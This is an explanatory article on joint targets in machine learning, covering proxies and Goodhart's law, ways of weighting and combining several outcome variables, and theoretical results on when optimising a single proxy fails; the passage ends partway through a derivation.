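# Joint targets in machine learning: combining several outcome variables instead of optimising one metric

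## Target variables, proxies and the ways of joining several into one

In machine learning, a joint target is a single quantity that developers build from several outcome variables and train a model to predict or maximise. A hospital's joint target, for example, might combine a patient's later costs, emergency visits and chronic illnesses into one score. More commonly, developers fit a model to one outcome, such as sales, clicks or medical costs. Combined measures are older than machine learning (an IQ test turns answers to many questions into one number), but people who build predictive models have a particular reason to want them, because the outcome in their data is seldom exactly what they care about, and a model that fits that outcome closely may serve their actual goal badly.

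A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, and estimates an outcome, called the target variable (or, in statistics, the dependent variable). A lender's model might use an applicant's income and past debts as features and default on the loan as its target variable. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its estimates as close as possible to the outcomes in past records. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each one. The reward plays the same role as the target variable, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In both cases, the developers have to choose one number for the computer to optimise.

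### From goal to proxy

The goal is what the designers want, and very often no database records it. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they settle on a target variable. Typical goals in this kind of work are the "authenticity" of a student's writing or the "healthcare need" of a patient, neither of which can be observed directly. A team that wants to predict such a thing must find a measured variable to stand in for it, called a proxy. Social scientists traditionally decide what they want to measure, design a test for it, and only then collect data. The data scientists in the interviews mostly had to start from existing records. One of them considered length of hospital stay as a proxy for how ill a patient is, but pointed out that people may spend twelve hours in an emergency department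 because it is crowded or short of staff.

Goals go unmeasured for different reasons. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of hiring, where success is too subjective to record, so evaluators use past hiring decisions instead, which can reflect old prejudices. Amazon's recruiting algorithm, for instance, penalised applications from women's colleges. Welfare fraud is hard to record because it depends on what the claimant intended. The UK Department of Work and Pensions used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy, which lumps honest mistakes together with fraud. Coston explains that ordinary testing tends not to catch such problems because developers usually test a model against the same proxy they trained it on. A model that faithfully reproduces prejudiced hiring decisions will therefore score well.

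Even when outcomes can be observed directly, developers have to choose which one to predict. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, give the example of an employer filling a sales position, who could predict annual sales, how well the applicant will work with others, or whether customers will enjoy dealing with them. A creditor predicting loan default has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default. In the best-known case of a bad choice, an algorithm used healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare need and so put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

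A proxy that tracks the goal well in old records can also stop tracking it once people start basing decisions on it. This is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people use it for control, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

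Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line". He concedes that the oil shock and high inflation of the period would have upset some of these relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for exactly the monetary measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

### The chicks that died

Vincent Warmerdam's *Goodhart, Bad Metric* (2019) gives an example in which nobody cheats or even reacts to the measure. It uses a small public dataset on the growth of chicks. According to R Documentation's *Weight versus age of chicks on different diets*, researchers put groups of chicks on four protein diets and weighed them at birth, every second day until day 20, and again on day 21. The table has 578 rows, with columns for weight, time, chick identifier and diet. Warmerdam fitted a model that predicts weight from time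 and diet. He tried nine settings and kept the one that performed best under ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the model on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth in turn.

A full record has twelve weighings, and the total of 578 is not a multiple of twelve, so at least one record must be incomplete. Warmerdam reads the short growth curves as premature deaths. The table has no column for survival, and a dead chick adds no more rows, so the model cannot account for deaths, however it is tuned. He adds that the diet with the best average growth might also be the one with the most deaths, but he does not work out whether it is.

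These invented figures show what could happen in that case. On diet A, 60% of chicks survive and the survivors reach 270 g. On diet B, 95% survive and reach 240 g. Judged by the survivors' weight alone, diet A is better by 30 g. But if chicks that died are counted as 0 g, the average per chick started is 0.60 × 270 = 162 g on diet A and 0.95 × 240 = 228 g on diet B, so diet B is better. Diet A would need a survival rate of about 84% to match it.

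The deaths might even be the reason why diet A looks good. Ten chicks on it might include six on course for 270 g and four weak ones on course for 150 g. If all ten lived, they would average 222 g, less than on diet B. If the four weak ones die, the survivors average 270 g. A farmer who searched through hundreds of diets for the highest average weight would be liable to pick diets that rank highly because of this effect. The missing column would then be only part of the problem, because the search itself would favour diets for which the proxy is a poor guide to the goal.

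Weight per chick started is a joint target that combines survival and weight. It includes a judgement that a dead chick is worth exactly zero grams. This suits somebody who sells meat by weight and pays nothing for the chicks. Somebody who minds the deaths for their own sake would want to count them more heavily, and the data cannot show which of the two is right.

### Weights and units

Multiplying works for the chicks because survival times body weight has a natural meaning, the meat a farmer gets per bird. The product of most outcomes has no such meaning, so developers usually add them instead. Each outcome gets a weight (from here on, a number for how much the outcome counts, not a chick's mass). The weights sum to one, so two outcomes that matter equally each get 0.5.

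When targets are added, the result can depend on their units, as the two invented diets show. If body mass in grams and survival as a fraction each have a weight of 0.5, diet A scores 0.5 × 270 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 135.3 and diet B scores 120.5. Survival contributes less than half a point to either total, so in practice the target is still body mass alone. With mass in kilograms, A scores 0.435 and B scores 0.595, so B now ranks higher even though the chicks and the stated weights are the same.

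The usual remedy is to standardise, which means to express each outcome as a distance from its average, in units of its typical spread:

$$z = \frac{y - m}{s}$$

Here $y$ is the raw outcome, $m$ its average and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose the farmer has records for many diets, with an average body mass of 250 g and a standard deviation of 20 g, and an average survival of 80% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (these figures are also invented). Diet A is then one standard deviation above average on mass and two below on survival, for a joint score of −0.5. Diet B is half a standard deviation below on mass and one and a half above on survival, for a score of +0.5. The scores are now the same whether mass is measured in grams or kilograms, and the weights set how much each standardised outcome counts. Diet A comes out ahead only if the weight on body mass is above 0.7.

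Standardising does not make the choice neutral, however. If the farmer's records included a few disastrous diets, survival might vary by 30 points instead of 10. If the averages stayed the same, a 20-point shortfall in survival would then look small, and diet A would be ahead again.

| How the farmer scales the two outcomes (weights 0.5 and 0.5) | Diet A | Diet B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
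| Grams and fraction surviving | 135.3 | 120.5 | A |
| Kilograms and fraction surviving | 0.435 | 0.595 | B |
| Standardised, survival varies by 10 points | −0.50 | +0.50 | B |
| Standardised, survival varies by 30 points | +0.17 | 0.00 | A |

Percentiles, another common scale, keep the order of the cases but discard the distances between them, so they can produce yet another ranking. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that the choice of standardisation influences the results, and the last two rows of the table suggest that this can happen easily. Readers told that two outcomes "count equally" in a score should ask which set of cases the developers used to standardise them.

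### Three places to combine

Developers can join outcomes at different stages of the work. For example, Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, consider ranking documents, as a search engine does, when each may have two yes-or-no labels, one for whether a human rater judged it relevant to the query and one for whether the user clicked on it. In general, let case $i$ have features $x_i$ and $K$ outcomes, let $z_i^{(k)}$ be the $k$-th outcome on the common scale, and let the weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ be zero or more and sum to one. The function $\ell$ measures the error between an estimate and an outcome.

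In label combination, the developers merge the outcomes first and train one model $\hat f$ on the result:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i \ell\Big(f(x_i),\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

The formula defines the best model $f$ as the one with the smallest total error, where each case has a single merged outcome. In the search engine example, each document gets one grade that combines its relevance and click labels, and the model learns to predict that grade. Papers also call the merged outcome an "index variable" and the procedure "label aggregation". Outcomes can be multiplied as well as added. Lukasik and colleagues explain that adding yes-or-no labels counts how many of them a document has, while multiplying them gives a one only if the document has them all. The chick example uses multiplication, with survival as the yes-or-no label.

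In prediction combination, the developers train one model per outcome and merge the predictions at the end:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \hat f_k(x)$$

Here $\hat f_k$ is the model for outcome $k$, with its predictions on the common scale. The search engine would have one model for relevance and another for clicks, and would rank documents by the weighted sum of the two estimates. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this an index model and describe one in public use, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which sets priorities for housing services for homeless people. It adds up three predictions about the next twelve months: the likelihood of inpatient mental health care, of a jail booking, and of four or more emergency-room visits. One advantage is that each model can be trained with whatever procedure suits its outcome. The predictions need standardising even where the outcomes already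 share a scale. A model for an outcome that is hard to predict tends to give estimates close to the average, which would otherwise have little influence on the sum.

In loss combination, there is one model and the outcomes stay separate, but the developers add up the errors:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i),\ z_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Training improves a weighted sum of two measures, one of how well the search engine's single ranking agrees with the raters and one of how well it agrees with the clicks. This is also called loss aggregation or linear scalarisation. When the measures are scores rather than errors, as in the ranking problem of Lukasik and colleagues, training maximises the sum.

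Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that, with linear regression, the first two methods give identical predictions when they use the same weights and scales. In general, however, the three methods can rank cases differently.

Some practitioners interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues also joined outcomes in looser ways than these formulas, which the paper calls "composing". One data scientist wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of college freshmen and built the target from school grades and standardised test scores. The data scientist fitted a regression that predicts grades from test scores, and counted students as having a work-ethic problem if their grades fell below the prediction. Subtracting the predicted grades removed the part of the grades that the data scientist did not want, whereas adding grades and test scores would have measured something like general academic strength.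 The data scientist recalled that the predictions lined up with later retention and graduation, which gives the measure some support, though one practitioner's recollection is weak evidence.

### Neighbouring techniques

In multi-task learning, developers train a model on several outcomes together so that learning about one outcome helps predict the others. They want good performance on each outcome separately, whereas a joint target yields one score per case, from a model that may not be the best available for any of the outcomes. For the chicks, a multi-task model would give accurate forecasts of body mass and survival, but the farmer would still have to weigh the two against each other, by formula or by judgment, to choose a diet. A multi-task model can also supply the separate predictions used in prediction combination.

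Adding input variables can improve a model's predictions, but it leaves the target variable unchanged. If the experimenters had recorded each chick's breed, its hatching weight and the temperature of the shed, a model with those features would probably predict body mass more accurately. It would still predict only body mass, so a diet that kills four chicks in ten would look no worse. If the target variable is the wrong one, better predictions may only make people more confident in acting on it.

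### Pareto optimality

Some options can be compared without weights. Suppose a third invented diet, C, produces survivors of 235 g with 90% survival. Diet B is better than C on both outcomes, so a farmer who cares about these two outcomes has no reason to choose C. One option Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option dominates it. Among the three diets, A and B are both Pareto optimal, because A produces heavier survivors than B but has a lower survival rate.

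The same definition applies to models, with accuracy on each outcome replacing grams and survival. Lukasik and colleagues argue that a useful solution must be Pareto optimal, but that this is not sufficient, because a model that serves one outcome at the complete expense of the others can also be Pareto optimal. They took queries from a public collection of searches and had Google's Gemini model estimate how relevant and how engaging various documents were. For the question "What is another name for rust?", a document with high engagement and low relevance explains how rust forms and gives a chemical formula, but lacks the plain answer. A document with high relevance and low engagement contains the words "iron oxide", but then digresses into how to clean a knife with a potato. For a query about the cost of building a deck with a hot tub, the engaging document prices only the deck and the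 relevant one only the tub. Lukasik and colleagues think that relevance should probably take priority for the rust question, but see less reason for this with the deck query, which is more open-ended. The relevance and engagement figures are one language model's estimates, so the examples illustrate a conflict between outcomes but don't show how common it is.

Pareto optimality therefore eliminates some options, but the hard part, choosing among the rest, depends on the weights. In the standardised example, where survival varied by 10 points, a weight on body mass below 0.7 selects diet B and a weight above 0.7 selects diet A. No positive weights would select diet C, because B is better than C on both terms of the sum.

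### What the evidence has to settle

Whether a joint target is worth using is an empirical question. Researchers first need to know whether training on a single proxy distorts results, and by how much. This requires a measure of the goal that was not used in training, because the proxy alone cannot show how far it is from the goal. They also need to know whether a joint target brings results closer to the goal than a well-chosen single outcome would. A fair test keeps the data and the type of model fixed and changes only the target. Any improvement then has to be weighed against the drawbacks of joining outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues met data scientists who had considered or tried multi-outcome models and gave them up because co-workers distrusted the models or the code was harder to maintain. Every further outcome also needs data and adds another number that optimisation can push up in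 unwanted ways.

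## Theory: why one proxy fails and when several do better

There are two main theoretical arguments for joint targets. The first is that every proxy contains errors, some of which cancel when developers average several proxies. The second is that a proxy may leave out part of the goal, and a system that optimises the proxy will tend to do worse on the missing part. The two arguments lead to different choices of outcomes, because combining several measures of the same thing helps cancel errors but does nothing for a part of the goal that none of them covers.

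### Averaging out noise

Suppose a school wants to admit the applicants who understand mathematics best. Let $G$ be an applicant's understanding, which nobody can observe directly, and let the score on an entrance test be $G$ plus an error that comes from luck, tiredness and misread questions. Suppose also that understanding and error are unrelated, that both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) around zero, and that both have a variance of 1, variance being the square of the standard deviation. If the school selects on a score $M$ whose error has variance $v$, the expected understanding of an applicant with score $s$ is

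$$E[G \mid M = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G, M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\, s = \frac{1}{1+v}\, s$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much understanding and score vary together. It equals the variance of $G$, which is 1 here, because the error is uncorrelated with understanding.

With one test, the error variance $v$ is 1 and the expected goal rises by 0.5 for each unit of score. An applicant who scores 2 points above average is probably about 1 point above average in understanding, and the other point is luck. If the school averages four tests with independent errors, the error variance falls to a quarter and the expected goal rises by 0.8 for each unit of score.

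In practice the errors of different proxies often have a common source. If the same examiner writes all four tests and is fond of geometry, applicants who happen to like geometry will do too well on all of them. When every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the error variance of an average of $n$ tests is

$$v = \frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

For four tests with a correlation of 0.5, this gives $v = 0.625$ and an expected goal of 0.62 per unit. Adding more tests hardly helps, because $v$ cannot fall below 0.5 and the expected goal therefore cannot exceed 0.67 per unit. Two tests with independent errors would reach that figure.

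Gains per unit of score somewhat overstate the benefit of averaging, because an average of four tests varies less than a single test and so fewer applicants score 2. For a school with a fixed number of places, how well the admitted applicants understand the material matters more. The last column of the table shows this for a school that admits the top 1%.

| Score used for selection | Expected goal per unit of score | Average goal of the top 1% |
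|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| Four tests, independent errors | 0.80 | 2.38 |
| Four tests, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.09 |
| Any number of tests, errors correlated at 0.5 | below 0.67 | below 2.18 |
| A perfect measure of the goal | 1.00 | 2.67 |

Adding a bad enough proxy can make the average worse than the good one alone. If the school adds a second test whose error variance is 9 and counts both equally, the error variance of the average is 2.5, and the top 1% have a mean understanding of only 1.42. With a weight of 0.9 on the good test and 0.1 on the bad one, their mean understanding is 1.93, barely better than with the good test alone.

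In all of these cases, though, a higher score still means a higher expected value of the goal. The school will find its best applicants less impressive than their scores, but being more selective never makes its results worse on average. Ordinary noise therefore explains the disappointment, but not why optimising a proxy can do harm.

### When large errors are common

One possibility is that the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors occur more often than a bell curve implies. Under a bell curve, an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Under a power law, the chance of an error above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$ when $x$ is large. If $a$ is 3, an error above 20 is one-eighth as likely as an error above 10. Clerical mistakes can have a similar effect. If one score in a thousand has an extra zero typed on the end, a school that picks the top ten of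 10,000 applicants may pick only applicants whose scores were mistyped, and their understanding will be about average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of selecting cases by a proxy measure depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions. They treat the measure as the goal plus an unrelated error and select a shrinking top fraction of cases by the measure. If goal and error both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal within the selected group falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average goal of the selected cases first rises and then drops back to the average of the whole population. Along the way, the correlation within the group turns negative. A case with a low goal needs a larger error to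 reach the cut-off, and under a power law, errors above a higher threshold exceed it by more on average, so selected cases with lower goals tend to have higher measures. When the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier, and a measure whose errors have the lighter tail remains an excellent guide to the goal.

As long as the error is unrelated to the goal, however, selection cannot do worse than picking at random, because a case with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to pass the cut-off. Selection can do worse than random only when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which extreme errors are most common among the worst cases, and the average goal value of the selected cases falls without limit. They also simulated recommendation algorithms for a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the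 user has already watched. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best measured score reached only 986 on the goal, while another candidate reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this result suggests, but does not prove, that such failures happen in practice.

Averaging does not remove a heavy tail. With $n$ independent errors that follow the same power law, the chance of a large average error is approximately

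$$\Pr(\bar e > x) \approx n \Pr(e > nx) = n^{1-a}\, \Pr(e > x)$$

A very large average error almost always comes from one very large error in a single proxy. For the average to exceed $x$, that error has to exceed $nx$, because averaging divides it by $n$, and it can occur in any of the $n$ proxies. With five proxies and $a = 3$, an average error above a given level is 25 times rarer than a single error above it. The factor is 25 whether the level is 10 or 1,000, so the tail keeps its shape. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note in a list of ideas for future work that an average is as heavy-tailed as the worst error in it, and they suggest methods from robust statistics instead.

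The median (the middle value) is one such method. The median of five errors exceeds $x$ only if at least three of them do, and the minimum exceeds $x$ only if all five do:

$$\Pr(\mathrm{median} > x) \approx 10\, \Pr(e > x)^3, \qquad \Pr(\min > x) = \Pr(e > x)^5$$

If a single error exceeds 10 once in a thousand cases, the average of five does so about once in 25,000, the median once in 100 million, and the minimum once in a million billion. The upper tails of the median and the minimum are still power laws, but their exponents are three and five times as large, so a selector using either can be much stricter before giant errors dominate.

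These rules have drawbacks. When errors follow a bell curve, the median of five scores wastes information, with an error variance of about 0.29 against 0.20 for the average. The minimum has a thin upper tail but a heavy lower one, because a single very low score can rule out a good candidate. This may not matter to a school with far more good applicants than places, but it would matter a great deal to a doctor who uses the score to decide who gets treatment.

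The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent of each other and of the goal. A mistake common to all five proxies passes through a median or a minimum unchanged. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine what happens when the error depends on the goal. For bell curves, they find that the expected goal per unit of score, at high scores, is

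$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

where $a$ is now the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. With $c = 0$ this is the formula from the school example. Take the average of four independent tests, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. If stronger applicants also tend to have larger positive errors, perhaps because they get more coaching for the test, and $c$ is 0.25, then the expected goal falls from 0.8 to 0.71 per unit. If $c$ is −0.25, it rises to 1. Either way the goal keeps improving as the score goes up, provided that the goal varies more than the error.

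In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors go with small values of the goal, so selecting on the measure drives the goal towards zero, its minimum. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 for one setting of the tail and by 16 for a lighter one. A combining rule that thins the tail is therefore not safe in general, although the example depends on a particular link between goal and error. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how to aggregate several proxies, so there is not yet a general result on which rule works best when errors depend on the goal.

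### What the target leaves out

Averaging proxies does not help if they all miss the same part of the goal. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic. Science, art and physical education do not affect its score, so the school could have a reason to cancel art lessons even if its reading and arithmetic tests are very accurate.

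Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this worry into a mathematical model. The state of the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

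In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility eventually fell under continued optimisation for every pair of attributes used as the proxy. The fall need not be a disaster, because the size of the final loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If none can fall below zero, final utility rises with each attribute added to the proxy, from 10 with one to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and the maximum of 20 with all four.

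The loss is much worse when people cannot do without an attribute. Suppose three attributes share a budget of 3, and utility is the sum of their natural logarithms:

$$U = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 3$$

Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, and utility falls without limit as any attribute approaches zero. The best allocation is 1 unit of each, which gives a utility of 0. Now suppose the developers start from a state with too much of the third attribute and maximise $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$, which leaves that attribute out.

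| Third attribute | Each of the other two | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.6 | −1.02 | −0.43 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, because the world started with too much of the third attribute. After the second row, utility declines while the proxy keeps rising. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.06 but lowers utility by more than 2. Utility can keep falling without limit, even though the proxy can never exceed 0.81.

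A target can also include all three attributes but give them the wrong weights, say 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of one third each. The maximum of $0.2 \ln x_1 + 0.4 \ln x_2 + 0.4 \ln x_3$ lies at 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2, where utility is −0.15, a small loss for a weight that is 40% too low. In this example, including every attribute matters far more than weighting them precisely. The difference is one of degree, however, since a weight of 0.02 on the first attribute would lower utility by about 2.

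These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a law kept the third attribute at 0.5 or above, the loss from leaving it out of the target would be at most 0.25. If the budget had slack, or if the third attribute grew along with the other two, there would be less reason for it to shrink. The target with wrong weights does well only because it uses logarithms, which make the first units of each attribute count most. If the same weights were applied to the raw amounts, setting the first attribute to zero would give the best score. Weighted sums can fail in this way even when the target includes every attribute.

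Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the general condition under which leaving out any attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility. The set of states that stay within the resource limit and have at least a given utility must be compact, which roughly means that continuing to change the world in one direction eventually exhausts the resources or pushes utility below that level. The lowest possible value of some omitted attribute must also be low enough. Compactness holds, for instance, if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the resources needed for an extra unit of any attribute never approach zero. The logarithmic example does not fit the theorem exactly, because utility must also be defined for negative amounts, but the mechanism is the same.

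In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm in an actual case. In Neth's example, utility is $x + y$, where the attributes $x$ and $y$ cannot be negative and must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising $x$ alone gives about 4.25 units of $x$ and no $y$, which is a loss for somebody who starts with 3 units of each but a small gain for somebody who starts with 2 of each. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility lower than it was at the start.

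This condition is more useful for designing a joint target, because it suggests adding first the outcomes whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. Neth doubts that combining proxies solves the problem, because a set of proxies can still miss things that nobody can measure. That is a fair limit on the argument, but including what can be measured still helps. Manheim adds that even a crude or biased measure of a neglected outcome can be very useful, because it gives the outcome some weight where it had none. For example, the number of hours spent on art lessons is a poor measure of what pupils learn, but if the target includes it, cancelling the lessons lowers the score.

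Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe an alternative to a fixed joint target. At each step, the person gives the machine only two attributes to adjust, the one where extra resources would currently do most good and the one where they would do least, and the machine holds everything else constant. In the logarithmic example, if the attributes start at 0.6, 0.6 and 1.8, balancing the first and third gives 1.2, 0.6 and 1.2. Balancing the first and second then gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2, which raises utility from the initial −0.43 to −0.03. Further steps converge on the best allocation. Neth points out, however, that the person has to know how much every attribute matters at every step, and people use proxies because they lack this information.

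These models describe what can happen at the limit of optimisation, not how often it happens. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small simulated environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Because the rewards were random, that percentage is weak evidence about carefully chosen targets, but it does show that over-optimisation is neither rare nor inevitable.

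### Four mechanisms

Proxies can also fail in ways other than noise and omission. In a widely used 2018 taxonomy, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of failure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Combining proxies helps with some of these more than others.

Regressional failure is the noise problem from the school example. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a large error. Manheim gives the example of basketball. Height correlates with skill, but the very tallest people are unlikely to include the best players. A weighted sum of height, athleticism, mastery of skills and experience would predict ability better. Joint targets have their clearest advantage against this kind of failure, as long as the proxies' errors are not all the same.

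In extremal failure, the relationship between a proxy and the goal holds in the ordinary range but breaks down when the proxy takes extreme values. For example, heavier chicks might be healthier within the usual range of weights, but a breeder who pushed weight far beyond it could get birds too heavy to stand. A joint target can reduce this problem if it includes an outcome that gets worse at those extremes, such as how well the birds walk. Three measures of growth would probably all break down together. Developers therefore need some idea of what could go wrong at the extremes before they choose the outcomes, and experience from the ordinary range may not give them one.

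Causal failure occurs when people change a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Manheim observes that pupils who sit at the front of a class tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest pupils to the front should not expect them to improve much. Combining proxies does little by itself to solve this. If the teacher also rewarded tidy notebooks, another sign of a motivated pupil, the class could get a high joint score by changing seats and copying out notes neatly. Adding a test of what pupils have learned would help because learning affects the test score, not because there are now three measures.

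In the adversarial mechanism, people with their own goals react to the measure. If the teacher in Manheim's example announced that seat position would count towards the grade, pupils would compete for the front row. Manheim expects several metrics to be harder to game than one because they usually reward different behaviour, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that fooling several evaluators at once is harder than fooling one. This seems right when every measure is difficult to fake. But under a weighted sum, people can concentrate on whichever measure is easiest to inflate. If four measures count equally and one can be faked without limit, a cheat can gain 1 point overall by adding 4 points to that measure. Using the median or minimum instead would block this, at least until the cheat controls most or all of the measures.

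More measures also make cheating harder to detect. Manheim warns that designers of a complicated metric may struggle to see how people could exploit it, and that workers may be less motivated by a target they do not understand. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest using only one of several measures, drawn at random, so that people have to prepare for all of them. This might work about as well as averaging and would be cheaper when each measure is expensive, but they do not test this.

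### Workers who shift their effort

People can undermine a target without cheating, by spending more time on what it rewards. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of the results. The employee dislikes extra effort and risk. The employer pays a bonus for each unit of measured output, which depends partly on chance. If the tasks compete for the employee's time or energy, a bonus on a measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones. For example, a teacher with a bonus for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

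For two tasks of which only the first is measured, the best bonus per unit is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2 \left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's benefits from extra effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and $C_{12}$ describes how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. $r$ is how much the employee dislikes risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. Suppose $B_1$, $C_{11}$, $C_{22}$ and $r\sigma^2$ are all 1, and $C_{12}$ is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worthless to the employer, the best bonus is 0.57. If it is as valuable as the measured task, the best bonus is 0.29, and if it is twice as valuable, the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to help explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure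 part of the work.

Their model thus supports keeping a single measure but putting less pressure on it, a remedy often missing from arguments for joint targets. It also supports joint targets when a second measure is available, but the benefit depends heavily on that measure's quality. In the case where the second task is twice as valuable and the best bonus on the first was zero, the best bonus on the first rises to 0.5 if the employer can now measure the second task perfectly and pays for both. If the new measure has four times the noise variance of the old one, the best bonus on the first rises only to 0.11.

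## Theory and tests of the rule used to combine outcomes

Adding an outcome to a target may not affect the results, because the effect depends on the rule developers choose for combining outcomes. Some rules give one outcome hardly any influence, or favour options that do very well on one outcome and terribly on another. Developers may then get much the same results as from a single proxy.

### When the stage of combination makes no difference

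Label combination and prediction combination coincide under linear regression because of the way it makes predictions. It adds up the outcomes in the training data, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the features. Suppose the prediction for a new patient is 0.7 times Ann's outcome plus 0.3 times Ben's. On a common scale, Ann has 10 for costs and 2 for emergency visits, and Ben has 20 and 4. If the two outcomes count equally, Ann's merged outcome is 6 and Ben's is 12, which gives a prediction of 7.8. Separate models would predict 13 for costs and 2.6 for visits, and their average is also 7.8. The proof that Watson-Daniels and colleagues give is a general version of this calculation:

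$$M_X \sum_{k} w_k\, z^{(k)} = \sum_{k} w_k\, M_X z^{(k)}$$

Here $z^{(k)}$ lists every training case's value for outcome $k$, and $M_X$ is the table of multipliers. The left side is label combination and the right side is prediction combination.

The proof requires multipliers that do not depend on the outcomes. It also covers regression splines, which fit smooth curves, but not methods that use the outcomes to decide which features matter. For example, suppose a decision tree can split patients on only one yes-or-no question, costs depend only on whether a patient smokes, and emergency visits depend only on whether the patient lives alone. With one tree per outcome, each tree splits on the relevant feature, and the sum of the predictions separates patients with both risks, one risk or neither. A single tree trained on the merged outcome can split on only one of the features, so it may give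 all smokers the same score. A larger tree would remove the difference in this case.

Even with linear regression, the two methods give different results if developers rescale the predictions before adding them. Suppose both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, but the predictions have standard deviations of 0.8 for costs and 0.2 for visits, because visits are harder to predict. Dividing each prediction by its own standard deviation turns equal weights of 0.5 into 0.625 and 2.5, so a predicted change in visits counts four times as much as a change of the same size in costs. Developers who want every outcome to influence the ranking may prefer this. But if the weights express how much each outcome matters, it is better not to rescale the predictions, because a prediction near the average correctly reflects how little the features reveal.

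Loss combination gives the same result as label combination when the model minimises squared errors. For weights that sum to one,

$$\sum_k w_k \big(f - z^{(k)}\big)^2 = \Big(f - \sum_k w_k z^{(k)}\Big)^2 + \text{terms without } f$$

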